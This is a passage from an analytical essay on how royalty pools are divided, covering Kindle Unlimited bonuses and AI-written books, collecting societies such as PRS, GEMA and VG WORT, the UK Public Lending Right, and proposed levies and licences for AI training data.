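Amazon has also paid the most popular authors extra. For August 2014, it announced more than $500,000 in bonuses of up to $25,000 each, according to the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch. The recipients included the 100 most-read authors (Salvette, 2014, *More Money for the KDP Select Program*).

The main fund that month was $4.7 million, so the bonuses were large enough to affect how concentrated payments were. If their recipients had already earned 10% of the fund, an extra $500,000 would have raised their share of all payments to about 19%. Bonuses by rank also create a large gap in pay between the last author who qualifies and the next one down. From July 2015, Amazon based the bonuses on pages read, which gave authors near the cutoff a second reason to pad their books.

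The current bonus is discretionary, and Amazon doesn't list the "variety of customer signals in addition to pages read" that it uses. Secrecy makes the bonus harder to game, as with Spotify's undisclosed minimum number of listeners, but it also prevents authors from checking whether Amazon treated them fairly. Bonuses are probably now a smaller part of the total. Amazon's *Earn more with us* put authors' earnings from the service at $63.3 million for May 2025, $3.4 million more than that month's fund. If bonuses explain the whole difference, they made up about 5% of payments.

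### AI-written books and upload limits

Padding used to take some effort, even if only to copy old books into a new file. Language models can now produce a new novel for almost nothing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an estimate that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the titles released in 2025 contained AI text.

Many of these books have hardly any readers, so a fund that pays by page gives them very little money. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) excluded titles with almost no sales and ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. Novels in which the software flagged more than a quarter of the text made up 20% of titles and 12.1% of sales around launch, and none of them disclosed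 any AI use to readers.

The number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold over the period, while quarterly revenue grew ninefold. Part of this gap comes from the sample, which leaves out books published before 2023 and so starts with very few. A fairer comparison uses each book's sales up to 90 days after release. By that measure, books with no detected AI text earned less on average in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. They earned 35% more in the eighth, fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. The comparison is observational, so something else about those genres could explain the difference.

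Human-written books' lead over AI-heavy ones in share of sales was also 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to the shared pool, although they calculate revenue as units sold multiplied by price, which doesn't measure payments per page.

A fixed fund makes the harm to other authors more certain. Suppose AI-heavy books account for 12% of the pages subscribers read. The other authors then share 88% of the fund, whether subscribers read the AI-heavy books instead of theirs or in addition to them. With ordinary sales, an extra purchase of an AI-written novel would not reduce other authors' income. Amazon could make up the loss by enlarging the fund, but it is not obliged to.

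Amazon has responded mainly by limiting how fast people can publish. In September 2023, it capped new titles at three a day and began requiring publishers to tell it about AI-generated content, according to Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles*. It lowered the limit to ten titles in 2025 and to two per format per week from September 21, 2026, as Holloway (2026) reported in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*.

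The first limit allowed more than 1,000 books a year, and the current one allows 104 in each format. The current limit would slow down the romance author who reportedly released over 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year, but it wouldn't affect most of the prolific AI users in the study, who published dozens of books a year. Opening a second account would double the allowance, so the limit depends on identity checks. An author with 30 out-of-print novels would need 15 weeks to upload them as e-books, unless Amazon granted an exception.

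Amazon has not excluded AI-written books from the fund. A spokesperson told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, that it removes books that break its content guidelines, "whether AI-generated or not". When an author enrols an e-book, Amazon automatically enrols the audiobook read by its own synthetic voice. Kobo, a rival e-book seller, is stricter and rejected 45% of submitted titles, according to Holloway. Checking submissions before publication can keep out bad books that an upload limit would let through, but it costs more and can reject good ones.

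### Why user-centric payment doesn't fix a bad unit

Authors changed what they produced whenever Amazon changed what it counted. Dividing each subscriber's fee separately wouldn't have prevented this. Suppose Z pads its two pages to 20 and the system records that Cam read them all. Z's pay rises from $0.60 to $5.08 under pro-rata, and from $2 to $7.14 under the user-centric rule. The user-centric gain is larger because Cam reads little, so each added page moves a large part of Cam's fee to Z.

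The user-centric rule does limit the damage from padding. If Z padded the book to 2,000 pages, Z would receive $28.60 of the $30 under pro-rata but only $9.96 under the user-centric rule, because Z's share can only come from Cam's $10. Under the user-centric rule, the loss also falls entirely on Y, the other author Cam reads.

Audible, Amazon's audiobook service, uses list price as the unit. According to Caron, it splits what each member paid among the books that member listened to that month, in proportion to their list prices, and then pays authors a percentage. If a member pays $15 and listens to books priced at $20 and $10, the service assigns $10 to the first and $5 to the second. Raising the second book's price to $20 would increase its share to $7.50, even if the member listened to no more of it.

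Kindle+ instead converts listening into pages, using a formula Amazon hasn't published. The more pages the formula credits for each hour of listening, the larger the share of the money that goes to authors with audiobooks. A page counts once per subscriber, whether they read it or listen to it first. Caron worries that the added pages will lower the rate for e-books. Amazon has told some authors that it is adding money to prevent this, but hasn't told them how much.

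### Documents, words and tokens

A fund for AI training data would face the same choice. It could count documents, words or tokens, which are the pieces of text that language models process and are often shorter than a word. Suppose X contributes one book of 80,000 words, Y contributes nine essays totalling 18,000 words, and Z contributes 40 short posts totalling 2,000 words. Z's language needs three tokens per word, while X's and Y's need one. The table shows each contributor's share of $30.

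| Contributor | By document | By word | By token |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $0.60 | $24.00 | $23.08 |
| Y | $5.40 | $5.40 | $5.19 |
| Z | $24.00 | $0.60 | $1.73 |

Counting documents repeats the problem with borrowed books. X could publish each page of the book separately and collect most of the money. Counting words removes that incentive but rewards padding, which AI can now produce with almost no effort. A carefully checked table of measurements would also earn less than a rambling blog post.

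Tokens are a practical unit because developers already count them when they train a model. But companies split text into tokens differently, so the same book could have different lengths at two companies. A company that changed its method could cut someone's pay overnight, much as Amazon's 2016 recount did. Contributors could also raise their counts by using unusual spellings or symbols. In the table, Z is paid more because of how the software splits Z's language, not because Z's posts are more useful.

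A training fund that pays by volume, in any of these three units, would pay for text nobody wanted, whereas Amazon pays for Kindle pages only when a subscriber appears to have read them. Developers could reduce this problem by paying only for documents they choose to train on and by removing near-duplicates first. That would stop people from submitting the same article a thousand times, but not from submitting a thousand AI-written variations that differ enough to pass. Paying for use in AI answers would tie payment to demand again, but it requires a way to measure that use.

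Padding is less of a problem for models that companies have already trained, because nobody can add words to a finished dataset. For these models, the choice of what to count mainly determines whether the money goes to people who wrote a few long works or many short ones. The incentive to pad begins when a fund promises to pay for future data.

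## Collecting societies and the Public Lending Right

Collecting societies have to divide money using incomplete records. Amazon can see which pages its subscribers open, but nobody records every song a café plays or every article people copy. The societies let a radio station buy one licence instead of negotiating with thousands of songwriters. In the United Kingdom, the Performing Right Society (PRS) offers such licences on behalf of about 165,000 songwriters and 10,000 publishers. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Rowntree v PRS* (2026), which concerns royalties that PRS can't trace to their owners, describes how PRS works.

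### From a licence fee to a payment

Songwriters assign their performing rights to PRS. The publisher, or the writer if there is no publisher, then registers each song and states who owns what share of it. The publisher usually receives half of the royalties and the writers the other half. PRS rejects any registration that gives a publisher more than 50%.

Broadcasters and pubs buy blanket licences, which let them use any song in the catalogue, typically for a fixed fee. PRS counts all the uses and divides the fee among them, so a play has no set value until the count is finished. Large streaming services generally license specific repertoire instead, and each use already has a value before PRS distributes the money.

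Most streaming services and many radio stations give PRS full logs of what they played. Where use is repetitive, PRS takes a sample and assumes the rest was similar. Where it has too little data for a sample, as with pubs and restaurants, it pays by analogy, using records from somewhere else. Germany's music society, GEMA, puts 60% of what it collects for radio and recorded music played in public places into its radio pool, so a café that plays only local jazz helps to pay the musicians on the radio. The 60% share came to €67.6 million (GEMA, 2026).

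Societies also give some uses more weight than others. Page and Safir give the example of a society reserving 80% of television money for music in programmes and 20% for music in commercials. VG WORT, the German society for writers and their publishers, weights print journalism by circulation. Its distribution rules, the *Verteilungsplan* (2026), give writers 15 points if their newspaper sells more than 500,000 copies and one point if it sells 5,000. The larger paper sells more than 100 times as many copies but earns its writers only 15 times as many points, so the scale favours journalists at small papers.

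The society then deducts its costs, and often a contribution to social or cultural funds. GEMA takes a 9% commission on music streaming and, for social and cultural purposes, a further 1% of part of the money, according to its *Informationen zu den Sparten MOD S und MOD S VR* (2026). VG WORT's costs were about 9% of its domestic revenue in 2025. It gave €2.87 million to a fund for authors' pensions and health insurance and €0.7 million to a hardship fund, according to its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025*.

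With a 9% commission and PRS's usual split, a song's publisher would get $45.50 of every $100 in licence fees, and its writers would share another $45.50. The split for text varies more. VG WORT's rules give authors 50% of the money for copies of schoolbooks, 70% for free online articles and 100% for press clippings.

### A hybrid of pro-rata and user-centric payment

Most collecting societies try to keep the money from each source separate and divide it according to what that source played, which Page and Safir call a "licensee-centric" approach. If a society instead divided all its revenue according to total plays, a song would earn the same from one play at a disco with 500 dancers as from one radio broadcast to 50,000 listeners. Page and Safir consider this neither fair nor efficient. The licensee-centric approach treats each radio station or streaming service as the user-centric rule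 treats a subscriber, but it works like pro-rata among the listeners of any one station.

Suppose Ann and Ben, from the three-subscriber example, use one service, Cam uses another, and both services pass their customers' full fees to a collecting society. The society divides the first service's $20 among 90 uses, 80 of X and ten of Y, and the second service's $10 among Cam's ten uses.

| Creator | Pro-rata | Each service's fee divided separately | User-centric |
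|---|---|---|---|
| X | $24.00 | $17.78 | $10.00 |
| Y | $5.40 | $10.22 | $18.00 |
| Z | $0.60 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Ann's heavy listening still directs most of Ben's fee to X, but it no longer affects Cam's. The fewer people share a licence, the closer the result comes to the user-centric one. GEMA distributes online royalties this way. Its *Informationen zu den Ausschüttungen Online zum 01.07.2026* (2026) has separate entries for Spotify, Apple Music, SoundCloud and others. An AI fund could likewise keep each company's payment separate, so that a music software company's money didn't go to novelists.

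Page and Safir point out that broadcasting can't become fully user-centric, because nobody knows what each listener contributed or how much they valued a particular song. Keeping each licensee's fees entirely separate would also cost too much for small licensees, which is why societies pool the fees from pubs.

### VG WORT's payments for online articles

German law entitles writers to compensation when people copy their texts for private use. The money comes mainly from charges on printers, phones and other devices that can make copies. The collecting society VG WORT distributed €49.1 million of this money for online texts in 2025. About €39.3 million went to 47,713 authors, an average of €823 each, and €9.9 million went to 368 publishers, an average of about €26,800.

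Nobody can count private copies, so VG WORT counts visits. Authors and publishers put a digital tag on each text, and the tag records how often people open the text. To qualify, a text normally needs at least 1,800 characters and 1,500 visits a year, according to VG WORT's *Information zur geplanten METIS Reform* (2025). Only visits from Germany count, and the rules exclude any that the author or publisher caused. Texts of more than 10,000 characters in formally catalogued publications need only 375 visits, which helps academic writers with small audiences.

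An ordinary article needs at least 1,500 visits to earn anything from this scheme. Every text that reaches the minimum earns the same basic amount. Starting with payments in 2027, a reform will add 20% for texts with at least 15 times the minimum number of visits and 40% for those with at least 150 times. An article with 225,000 visits will then earn 1.4 times as much as one with 1,500, while pro-rata would pay it 150 times as much.

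Most tagged texts probably fall short. In 2025, the tags recorded 37.4 billion visits to 38.9 million texts, an average of about 960 each. A few very popular articles must raise that average, so the typical text has fewer.

The flat amount narrows the gap in pay between texts but not between authors. Someone with 100 qualifying articles earns 100 times as much as someone with one. It also gives writers a reason to split a popular article in two, since each half can qualify if it is long enough and readers open both. Buying fake visits is a little harder to plan because VG WORT usually doesn't set the year's minimum until the end of December. But the minimum has been 1,500 before, so a cheat has a good idea of how many to buy.

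VG WORT reformed the scheme because a 2023 study of what people copy found that it underpaid some kinds of text. At least 80% of the money will still depend on visits. Up to 20% will go to one-off payments for untagged texts with other evidence of an audience, such as copies in academic libraries, 50 e-book sales or a website with a million sessions a year. This lets writers claim when their publisher hasn't installed tags.

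The reform also caps payments for the first time. An author may receive at most 0.1% of the authors' money, and a publisher at most 10% of the publishers' money. Based on the 2025 totals, the limits would have been about €39,000 per author and €987,000 per publisher.

### The Public Lending Right

The British Public Lending Right pays authors, illustrators, translators and narrators when public libraries lend their books, including e-books and audiobooks. The money comes from a fixed government-funded pot, so a library doesn't pay more when it lends more. For loans between July 2024 and June 2025, the rate is 12.40 pence per loan, up from 11.76 pence the year before, according to the *Consultation on the Public Lending Right rate per loan* (2025) by DCMS, the UK's culture ministry. DCMS confirmed the rate in January 2026 (*Government response to a consultation on the Public Lending Right*,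 2026).

The UK's Public Lending Right is a pro-rata scheme with a floor and a cap. The British Library estimates how often people borrowed each registered book and sets the highest rate per loan that the fund can afford. Nobody receives more than £6,600 a year, and anyone who would earn less than £1 gets nothing. At the current rate, an author needs nine loans to reach the floor and about 53,000 to reach the cap. The fund is £6.54 million and more than 20,000 people receive payments, so the average payment is at most £327.

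Dividing the fund by the roughly 168 million loans DCMS uses for the year would give 3.9 pence a loan. The actual rate is more than three times as high, so most of those loans must earn nothing. Loans above the cap account for some of the difference, and books whose authors haven't registered may account for the rest. DCMS doesn't give a breakdown, so it isn't possible to work out from the total how much money the cap redistributes.

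Because the cap is a fixed sum, authors reach it with fewer loans as the rate per loan rises. In the 2018–19 scheme year, the rate was 9.03 pence with the same £6,600 limit, according to DCMS's *Public lending right explained* (2020). An author then reached the cap at about 73,000 loans. Someone with 60,000 loans was below the cap at that rate but would be above it now.

### How a cap changes the top share

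The British maximum of £6,600 is about 0.1% of the fund, almost the same percentage as VG WORT's new limit for authors, but it puts a tighter limit on the share that the top 1% can receive. With 20,000 recipients, the top 1% of the British scheme is 200 people, who can receive at most 20% of the fund. The top 1% of VG WORT's online authors is 477 people, who could receive up to 48% of the authors' money. These are upper limits, not estimates of actual earnings. DCMS expects the spread of payments to match previous years but doesn't give figures for it.

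The effect of a cap also depends on where the money above it goes. The Public Lending Right uses it to raise the rate for everyone else in the same year, while VG WORT adds it to the next year's pool. The table applies a $15 cap per creator to the $30 from Ann, Ben and Cam.

| Creator | Pro-rata | Cap, excess shared this year | Cap, excess kept for next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $24.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
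| Y | $5.40 | $13.50 | $5.40 |
| Z | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.60 |
| X's share of payments | 80% | 50% | 71% |

If the society shares the excess immediately, Y and Z receive 75 cents per use instead of 30. If it holds back the $9, they gain nothing this year, though some of the money may reach them later.

A cap on payments also limits fraud, since fake loans or visits earn nothing once a recipient reaches the maximum. But it gives recipients a reason to split their identities, which pro-rata does not. If X registered under two names with 40 uses each, each name would earn $12, below the cap, and X would again receive $24. A cap on each performer would have done little to limit Michael Smith, who spread his fake streams across many invented performers, so the cap has to apply to the person who collects the money.

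An author whose payments are capped might also want to leave the scheme, as a star might leave a streaming service that paid too little. This matters less for the Public Lending Right, because a novelist can't easily stop libraries from lending printed books they already own.

### Who receives unmatched money

Before PRS can pay a royalty, it has to identify the song, the people who own shares in it and where to send the money. Missing or misspelt information can prevent this, leaving money with no known owner, often called "black box" royalties. PRS divides this money in the same proportions as the royalties it can match, so a writer with 5% of the matched income also receives 5% of the unmatched money, as Complete Music Update's *PRS defeats Rowntree black box class action at appeal* explains.

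Dave Rowntree, the drummer of Blur, challenged this rule in court on behalf of PRS's songwriters. He argued that most of the unmatched money belonged to songwriters, since they far outnumber publishers, staff are less likely to know songwriters' names, and publishers have more resources to check their payments. PRS estimated that publishers had received about £55 million of unmatched royalties over the claim period, which began in March 2017. Rowntree's side said that foreign societies and other bodies might have paid publishers up to a further £150 million directly.

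The Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected the claim in August 2025, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in June 2026. For the purpose of the hearing, PRS accepted that data errors probably affected writers more than publishers. The judges held that this didn't make the rule unfair. They reasoned that nobody can know the true distribution, so a claimant has to propose a better rule, and Rowntree hadn't done so. In his written argument, he had raised the possibility of paying every member the same amount. The court found this implausible because it would favour writers whose songs are rarely played over stars such as Ed Sheeran, who may well have lost more to bad data.

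PRS had argued that it makes reasonable efforts to match royalties and that its rule is the best available approximation for the rest. Complete Music Update's *Court dismisses Dave Rowntree's black box lawsuit against PRS* quotes an earlier PRS statement that called the allegations "a fundamental misrepresentation of our policies and operations". Even if songwriters had won the whole £55 million and shared it equally, each would have received about £333 for the whole period. Rowntree's side expected to spend £13 million on the case.

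The judgment decided whether PRS had abused a dominant position under competition law, not whether pro-rata is the best use of unmatched money. Pro-rata is accurate if errors affect everyone's royalties at the same rate, but it favours the most successful members if errors are more common for small ones. Suppose a society matches all 80 uses of X but only half of the uses of Y and Z. Pro-rata then gives X $26.67 of the $30 instead of $24, Y $3 instead of $5.40, and Z 33 cents instead of 60.

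Small royalties may well be more likely to go unmatched. PRS tries to match money by hand only when the amount is at least £3, a threshold it has lowered from £5. Rowntree didn't challenge this policy, and checking every few pence could easily cost more than it recovered. An AI fund could give its unmatched money to a charity for artists, which the Court of Appeal thought would have been lawful for PRS. An equal payment to every member would be riskier, because anyone could collect it by registering a song nobody had played.

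### Deadlines under EU law

The EU's 2014 directive on collective rights management requires societies to pay rights holders within nine months of the end of the financial year in which they collected the money, unless they have objective reasons for a delay, such as missing data. Societies must also take steps to find the owners of unmatched money, including publishing lists of the works concerned. If they can't find an owner after three years, the members' assembly decides what to do with the money. Countries may require societies to spend it on social, cultural or educational activities for rights holders.

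Faster payment leaves members less time to claim. VG Bild-Kunst, the German society for visual artists, moved its annual claims deadline from June 30 to March 31 to meet the legal date for payments. Artists who miss the new deadline lose the money, according to VG Bild-Kunst's *Neuer Meldeschluss am 31. März* (2025).

The nine months also begin only when a society has collected the money, so payments can still arrive many years after people used a work. GEMA's October 2026 distribution covers music downloaded from the online shop Bleep as far back as 2018 (*Informationen zu den Ausschüttungen Online zum 01.10.2026*, 2026). Page and Safir found that several societies took between four and eighteen months to process licence revenue.

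### Who votes on the rules

Members of a society can change its allocation rule, a form of control that musicians on Spotify don't have. The directive gives every member a vote at the general assembly but lets countries restrict voting by length of membership or by earnings from the society, provided the restrictions are fair and proportionate. Votes based on earnings can entrench the rule that produced those earnings. If X, Y and Z voted in proportion to their pro-rata payments, X would have 80% of the votes and could block a switch to a user-centric rule.

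Many rights holders aren't full members of their collecting society. At the end of 2025, VG WORT had contracts with 367,745 authors and publishers but only 1,429 members, or 0.4%. The members' assembly approved the 2025 reform of online payments, including the caps on top earners, so a small electorate doesn't always vote to benefit the largest recipients.

PRS's governing council has ten writers, ten publishers, four independent members and the chief executive. This gives writers one seat for every 16,500 members and publishers one for every 1,000. The equal numbers reflect the usual equal split of royalties, not the size of each group. PRS says writers and publishers also have equal representation on the committee that approves distribution rules, which must act in the interests of all members. The tribunal thought Rowntree should have taken the complaint through these internal channels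 before going to court.

Cultural funds are also disputed, since they spend royalties on projects that some contributors may not support. The directive requires deductions to be reasonable and based on objective criteria. In 2019, an academic author sued VG WORT over its subsidies for printing scholarly books and its payments to the editors of collections. Two Munich courts ruled against these practices. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice whether societies may fund cultural projects in this way. VG WORT has suspended new subsidies and the payments to editors during the case. The directive also governs how societies license works, and *Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) examines whether Nordic societies' AI licences comply with it.

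### Samples and false claims

Sampling can be accurate for a large group but badly wrong for one person. The Public Lending Right collects data from a sample of libraries and scales it up to national totals. Suppose the sample covers a tenth of loans in a region, and an author has 200 loans a year, all in her home town. Those loans should earn her £24.80. She receives £248 if the sample includes the town's libraries, because each loan then counts as ten, and nothing if it doesn't. A bestselling author with readers everywhere faces much less risk, and the cap on payments may remove the rest of it.

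Samples that leave out part of the market create a more lasting problem, because the errors don't average out over time. GVL, the German society for performers and record producers, pays performers based mainly on how long a selected list of radio and television stations plays their recordings. VUT (2026), the association of Germany's independent labels, objects to GVL handling a proposed direct payment for streaming, because musicians whom those stations don't play would lose out even if they had many streams. VUT has its own interest in the matter, since its members are labels that pay performers under their own contracts. But its objection is sound wherever people stream different music from what radio plays.

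Full records don't help if the person who claims a work didn't make it. Societies rely on members to register works truthfully, but Smith passed off AI-made songs as his own. Public lists of unclaimed works carry a similar risk, because they help the real owners but also show dishonest claimants which works to target.

VG WORT can demand proof of authorship and pays for a new edition of a scholarly book only if at least 10% of the text is new. PRS requires publishers to register their agreements with writers. Such checks are worthwhile for a song that earns thousands of pounds, but a claim for £5 can take just as long to verify.

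## Proposed levies and collective licences for AI training

Outsiders usually have even less evidence of which works an AI model was trained on than of which songs a café plays on the radio. A developer may copy billions of web pages without publishing a list of them. Several organisations have therefore proposed a levy, which would raise money for creators without anyone having to prove that a company used a particular work. Some collecting societies instead offer licences at prices they set themselves.

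### Open Future's single European fund

Open Future wants AI companies to pay a percentage of their EU revenue into one EU-level fund. A company would owe this once it sold access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content, wherever it had trained the model.

In return, companies could train on anything publicly available. EU law already lets people copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the owner has reserved that use. Open Future would end these reservations for public content. Anyone who wanted to keep a work out of training would have to put it behind a paywall or another access control, and could then license it separately. The proposal doesn't cover chatbots that look up web pages while answering a question, so news publishers could still negotiate over that use.

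Losing the right to refuse would do more harm to people who need to show their work publicly. A newspaper can put its archive behind a paywall, but an illustrator who finds clients through a public portfolio can't hide it without losing work, so she would have to accept whatever the fund paid.

Open Future argues for a collective scheme on the grounds that individual licensing can't cover most of the material models are trained on. The largest developers make deals with the largest rights holders, which leaves out individual creators and smaller AI companies. If a year's use of a blog is worth €2, neither side will spend an hour negotiating over it.

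The levy would exempt research and the release of open-source models, but a company that sold access to an open-source model would have to pay. Open Future has not settled exactly where to draw that line or how to measure "deemed model access", which presumably means use of a model that a company builds into another product without selling access separately. A low valuation of that use could shrink the fund, as Spotify's bundles shrank the pool for songwriters. If a company sold a €20 office subscription and attributed only €1 of it to the model, a 1% levy would raise one cent.

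### Mistral's levy and what it would raise

Mistral, a French AI developer, called for a similar levy in March 2026. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in the *Financial Times* that European developers face a "fragmented legal environment" while American and Chinese rivals train under looser rules, according to Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026). Every commercial provider in Europe, including foreign ones, would pay the levy. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* adds that the payment would protect providers from liability for training on material accessible online, and that companies could still sign ordinary licences.

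Reports differ on the levy's rate. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* gives 1% to 1.5% of revenue, while Tech.eu cites a report of 1% to 5% that Mistral didn't confirm. At 1% to 1.5%, every €1 billion of European revenue would raise €10 million to €15 million. Matching the €49.1 million that Germany's VG WORT distributed for online texts in 2025 would take €3.3 billion to €4.9 billion of revenue. The levy would also have to cover music, images and film, and the rest of Europe.

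Mistral would spend the money on new content and on support for Europe's cultural sectors. A novelist whose books had helped to train a model would have no claim unless she also won a grant for a new book. Fake plays couldn't increase her share of such a fund, but applicants would have a reason to influence whoever awarded the grants.

European Business Magazine compares the plan to a "compulsory purchase order" because creators could no longer refuse or negotiate a price. This objection is strong for a large publisher, which could probably get a better deal by itself, but weaker for a poet whom no AI company would contact. Mistral has an interest in the outcome, since it would swap an uncertain legal risk for a predictable cost. Open Future consulted Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs on its own proposal, though it takes sole responsibility for it.

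### Licences from collecting societies

GEMA, the German music society, asks for far more. Its *Two components* proposes that a provider of generative AI pay 30% of all the net income its model or system generates, including subscription fees, with a minimum royalty when the provider earns little or nothing. If net income and revenue were the same, a music generator earning €100 million would pay GEMA €30 million, compared with €1 million to €1.5 million under Mistral's levy.

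A 30% rate might suit a company that sells only AI music, but a general chatbot couldn't pay it separately for every kind of work. If societies for music, text, images and film each asked for 30%, they would claim 120% of the chatbot's income. They would have to agree on one rate and how to split it, which is roughly what a single fund would do by law.

GEMA has a separate licence, PLAI, for tools that help musicians with tasks such as analysis and transcription. GEMA distinguishes these tools from generative AI because their output doesn't compete with the songs used to train them. A levy with one rate for all models would not reflect that difference.

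In 2025, the Swedish collecting society STIM launched a music licence that requires AI companies to use software that traces generated music back to existing songs. The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency announced a licence for training on text the same year. A voluntary licence covers only the rights that members have given their society, while a levy can cover everyone's work. Societies must also divide the money they collect, and if they can't trace which works influenced an AI's output, they must rely on other records, such as radio plays or streams.

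### How private copying levies work

Europe has long collected money for uses that nobody can record. Morais Leitão, a Portuguese law firm, names private copying levies as the precedent for Mistral's plan. These charges on devices fund VG WORT's payments for online texts, and similar ones cover music and film. Manufacturers or importers pay them whether the buyer of a phone copies songs onto it or only makes calls.

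Societies then usually split the money among groups, such as authors and producers, before dividing each group's share among the people in it. French law fixes the first split for sound recordings at half to authors, a quarter to performers and a quarter to producers.

In the second stage, a society relies on proxies for the copying it can't measure, such as sales, broadcasts, surveys and the website visits that VG WORT counts. The distribution plan of the performers' society GVL (2025) sets out when it may use such methods. GVL must pay someone's share of use if it can establish that share "with adequate means". Otherwise, it applies general rules that take account of how much people used a performance and of its cultural or artistic significance. The plan also permits minimum thresholds for collecting data and making payments.

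Surveys can include free material, which may make them seem fairer than sales figures. But like the library samples behind the Public Lending Right, they can miss writers whose work few people copy. If one person in 10,000 copies a writer's work, a survey of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of missing her.

An AI levy would have the same difficulty, and popularity is probably a worse proxy for training than for private copying. People tend to copy things they like, so sales and visits are at least related to what they copy at home, but a model may learn as much from an obscure manual as from a bestseller.

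Using the same proxy for two pools can also make fraud more profitable. In the earlier rough calculation, based on Yu's model, a fake streaming account needed about 1,030 plays a month to break even. If an AI fund added 10% to musicians' streaming income and shared the money in proportion to streams, the break-even point would fall to about 935. A fake account could then make a profit within Deezer's cap of 1,000 plays per user.

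### Contributors whom the proxies miss

To see who loses, suppose an AI levy raises $30 and a developer trained its model on 100 texts: 80 by X, 18 by Y and two by Z. X and Z sell their work and belong to a collecting society, and X makes 90% of their combined sales. Y posts everything online for free and belongs to no society. The last column reserves 20%, an illustrative figure, for libraries, archives and other stewards of public content.

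| Recipient | By texts in the training data | By sales | By sales, after 20% for stewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $24.00 | $27.00 | $21.60 |
| Y | $5.40 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Z | $0.60 | $3.00 | $2.40 |
| Stewards | $0.00 | $0.00 | $6.00 |

Y wrote 18% of the texts and receives nothing under the sales proxy. Real people in this position include forum users who answer technical questions, amateur reviewers and programmers who publish free code. Many of them own the copyright in what they wrote, but they have no sales for a society to count, and most have never had a reason to join one.

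The stewards' share proposed by Open Future only partly solves this. Open knowledge projects would also qualify, so if Y wrote for Wikipedia, the project might receive some of the $6, but Y would benefit only indirectly. A commercial forum might not qualify, and paying it would still leave out the people who wrote the posts.

Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* argues that a fund has to make an explicit political choice about who counts as a contributor. Its list includes open-access publishers, Wikipedia, public broadcasters and publicly run AI infrastructure. An Indian government department proposed a mandatory payment linked to AI revenue in a December 2025 working paper, and *Who pays for the commons* criticises the proposal for remaining tied to copyright. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) moves furthest from copyright. The organisation, which publishes free licences for sharing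 work, supports a levy for a general "open information ecosystem fund" but not an individual right to payment. That would avoid the need to find Y, but neither Y nor anyone else would be paid personally.

A law could instead require societies to pay non-members on the same terms as members. This would help a blogger with measurable traffic, but there are millions of short posts, many under pseudonyms, and checking who wrote each one would cost more than the payment. I think institutional funding is therefore the more realistic way to support small online contributions, provided nobody presents it as payment to the contributors.

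### Fees that stop at publishers and labels

Belonging to a society doesn't guarantee that an author gets the money either. *A Human Right to AI Remuneration?* (October 2026), by Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, argues that AI licensing fees may bypass creators. Writers and musicians often transfer their copyright to a publisher or label, so the company receives the licence fee for AI training first, as Rijo reported in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (2026). Stronger copyright can therefore raise the company's income without raising the creator's.

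Izyumenko challenges the claim that AI payments protect creators' human rights. The European Parliament made a version of this claim in March 2026, when it called widespread infringement by AI companies a violation of creators' "fundamental rights". A 1966 United Nations covenant does protect people's "moral and material interests" in works they created. Izyumenko distinguishes that protection from copyright, which a company can buy. A society that collects money in the name of creators' rights has to show that creators receive some of it.

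The remedies she examines include a general AI levy for culture and a "residual" right to payment, which the creator keeps after the copyright passes to someone else. She sees one likely problem with the levy, which is that it could fund new projects and give nothing to the people whose work trained the models. She finds that a residual right would pay those people, but each payment may be tiny.

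Open Future combines a claim that nobody can waive with a guaranteed portion for authors and performers. Suppose musician X's label passes on a quarter of its licence income. If the label received X's $24 from the first column of the table, X would get $6. If the law reserved half for performers, X would get $12, and no contract could take it away. A ban on waivers alone would protect X's claim but not set its size. Without the ban, the next standard contract might require X to give up the guaranteed half.

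Even a right that X can't sign away doesn't fully determine the final split. A label that expected to lose $6 of AI money could offer a new artist a smaller advance. Artists with existing contracts would be safer, because the label can't easily change terms it has already agreed to.

Copying levies have led to the same dispute in European courts. In *Hewlett-Packard v Reprobel* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Belgium couldn't give publishers part of the compensation owed to authors without requiring the publishers to let authors benefit from it. A 2019 directive then allowed countries to give publishers a share. Publishers received about a fifth of the money from Germany's scheme for online texts in 2025.

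Some proposals bypass publishers and labels. *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (Senftleben, 2023) proposes a levy on AI output, which collecting societies would put into social and cultural funds that improve authors' living and working conditions. These funds would help authors according to need or artistic plans, so a successful author whose work contributed a lot might receive nothing.

### The cost to developers

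A charge set as a percentage of revenue is fairly light for small companies. A start-up with €1 million of European revenue would owe €10,000 to €15,000 at Mistral's reported rates, and one with no sales would owe nothing. GEMA's minimum royalty is harder on a company that has no customers yet. The paper *Removing copyright obstacles to AI training while ensuring author remuneration* argues more generally that demanding payment before training is likely to impede AI innovation, and it looks for alternatives. A charge on later sales avoids the upfront cost.

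Customers would probably bear part of the charge. If a company passed on all of a 1.5% levy, a €20 subscription would rise by 30 cents. That seems unlikely to deter many people, though a charge of 30% of income would be more likely to. A company that was losing money would still pay, because the levy is on revenue rather than profit.

Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, describes a trade-off between easier access to training data and direct benefits for its owners. He asks whether strengthening creators' position is worth giving up economic gains from AI. This is a better argument against letting owners refuse access than against a levy, because Open Future's scheme would widen access to public content and charge for it afterwards. BILETA, an association for technology law in Britain and Ireland, also recommended that the UK government combine a broad exception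 for data mining with an AI levy to compensate creators. It justified the exception by arguing that more data makes models more accurate.

### Paying for a use that may be lawful

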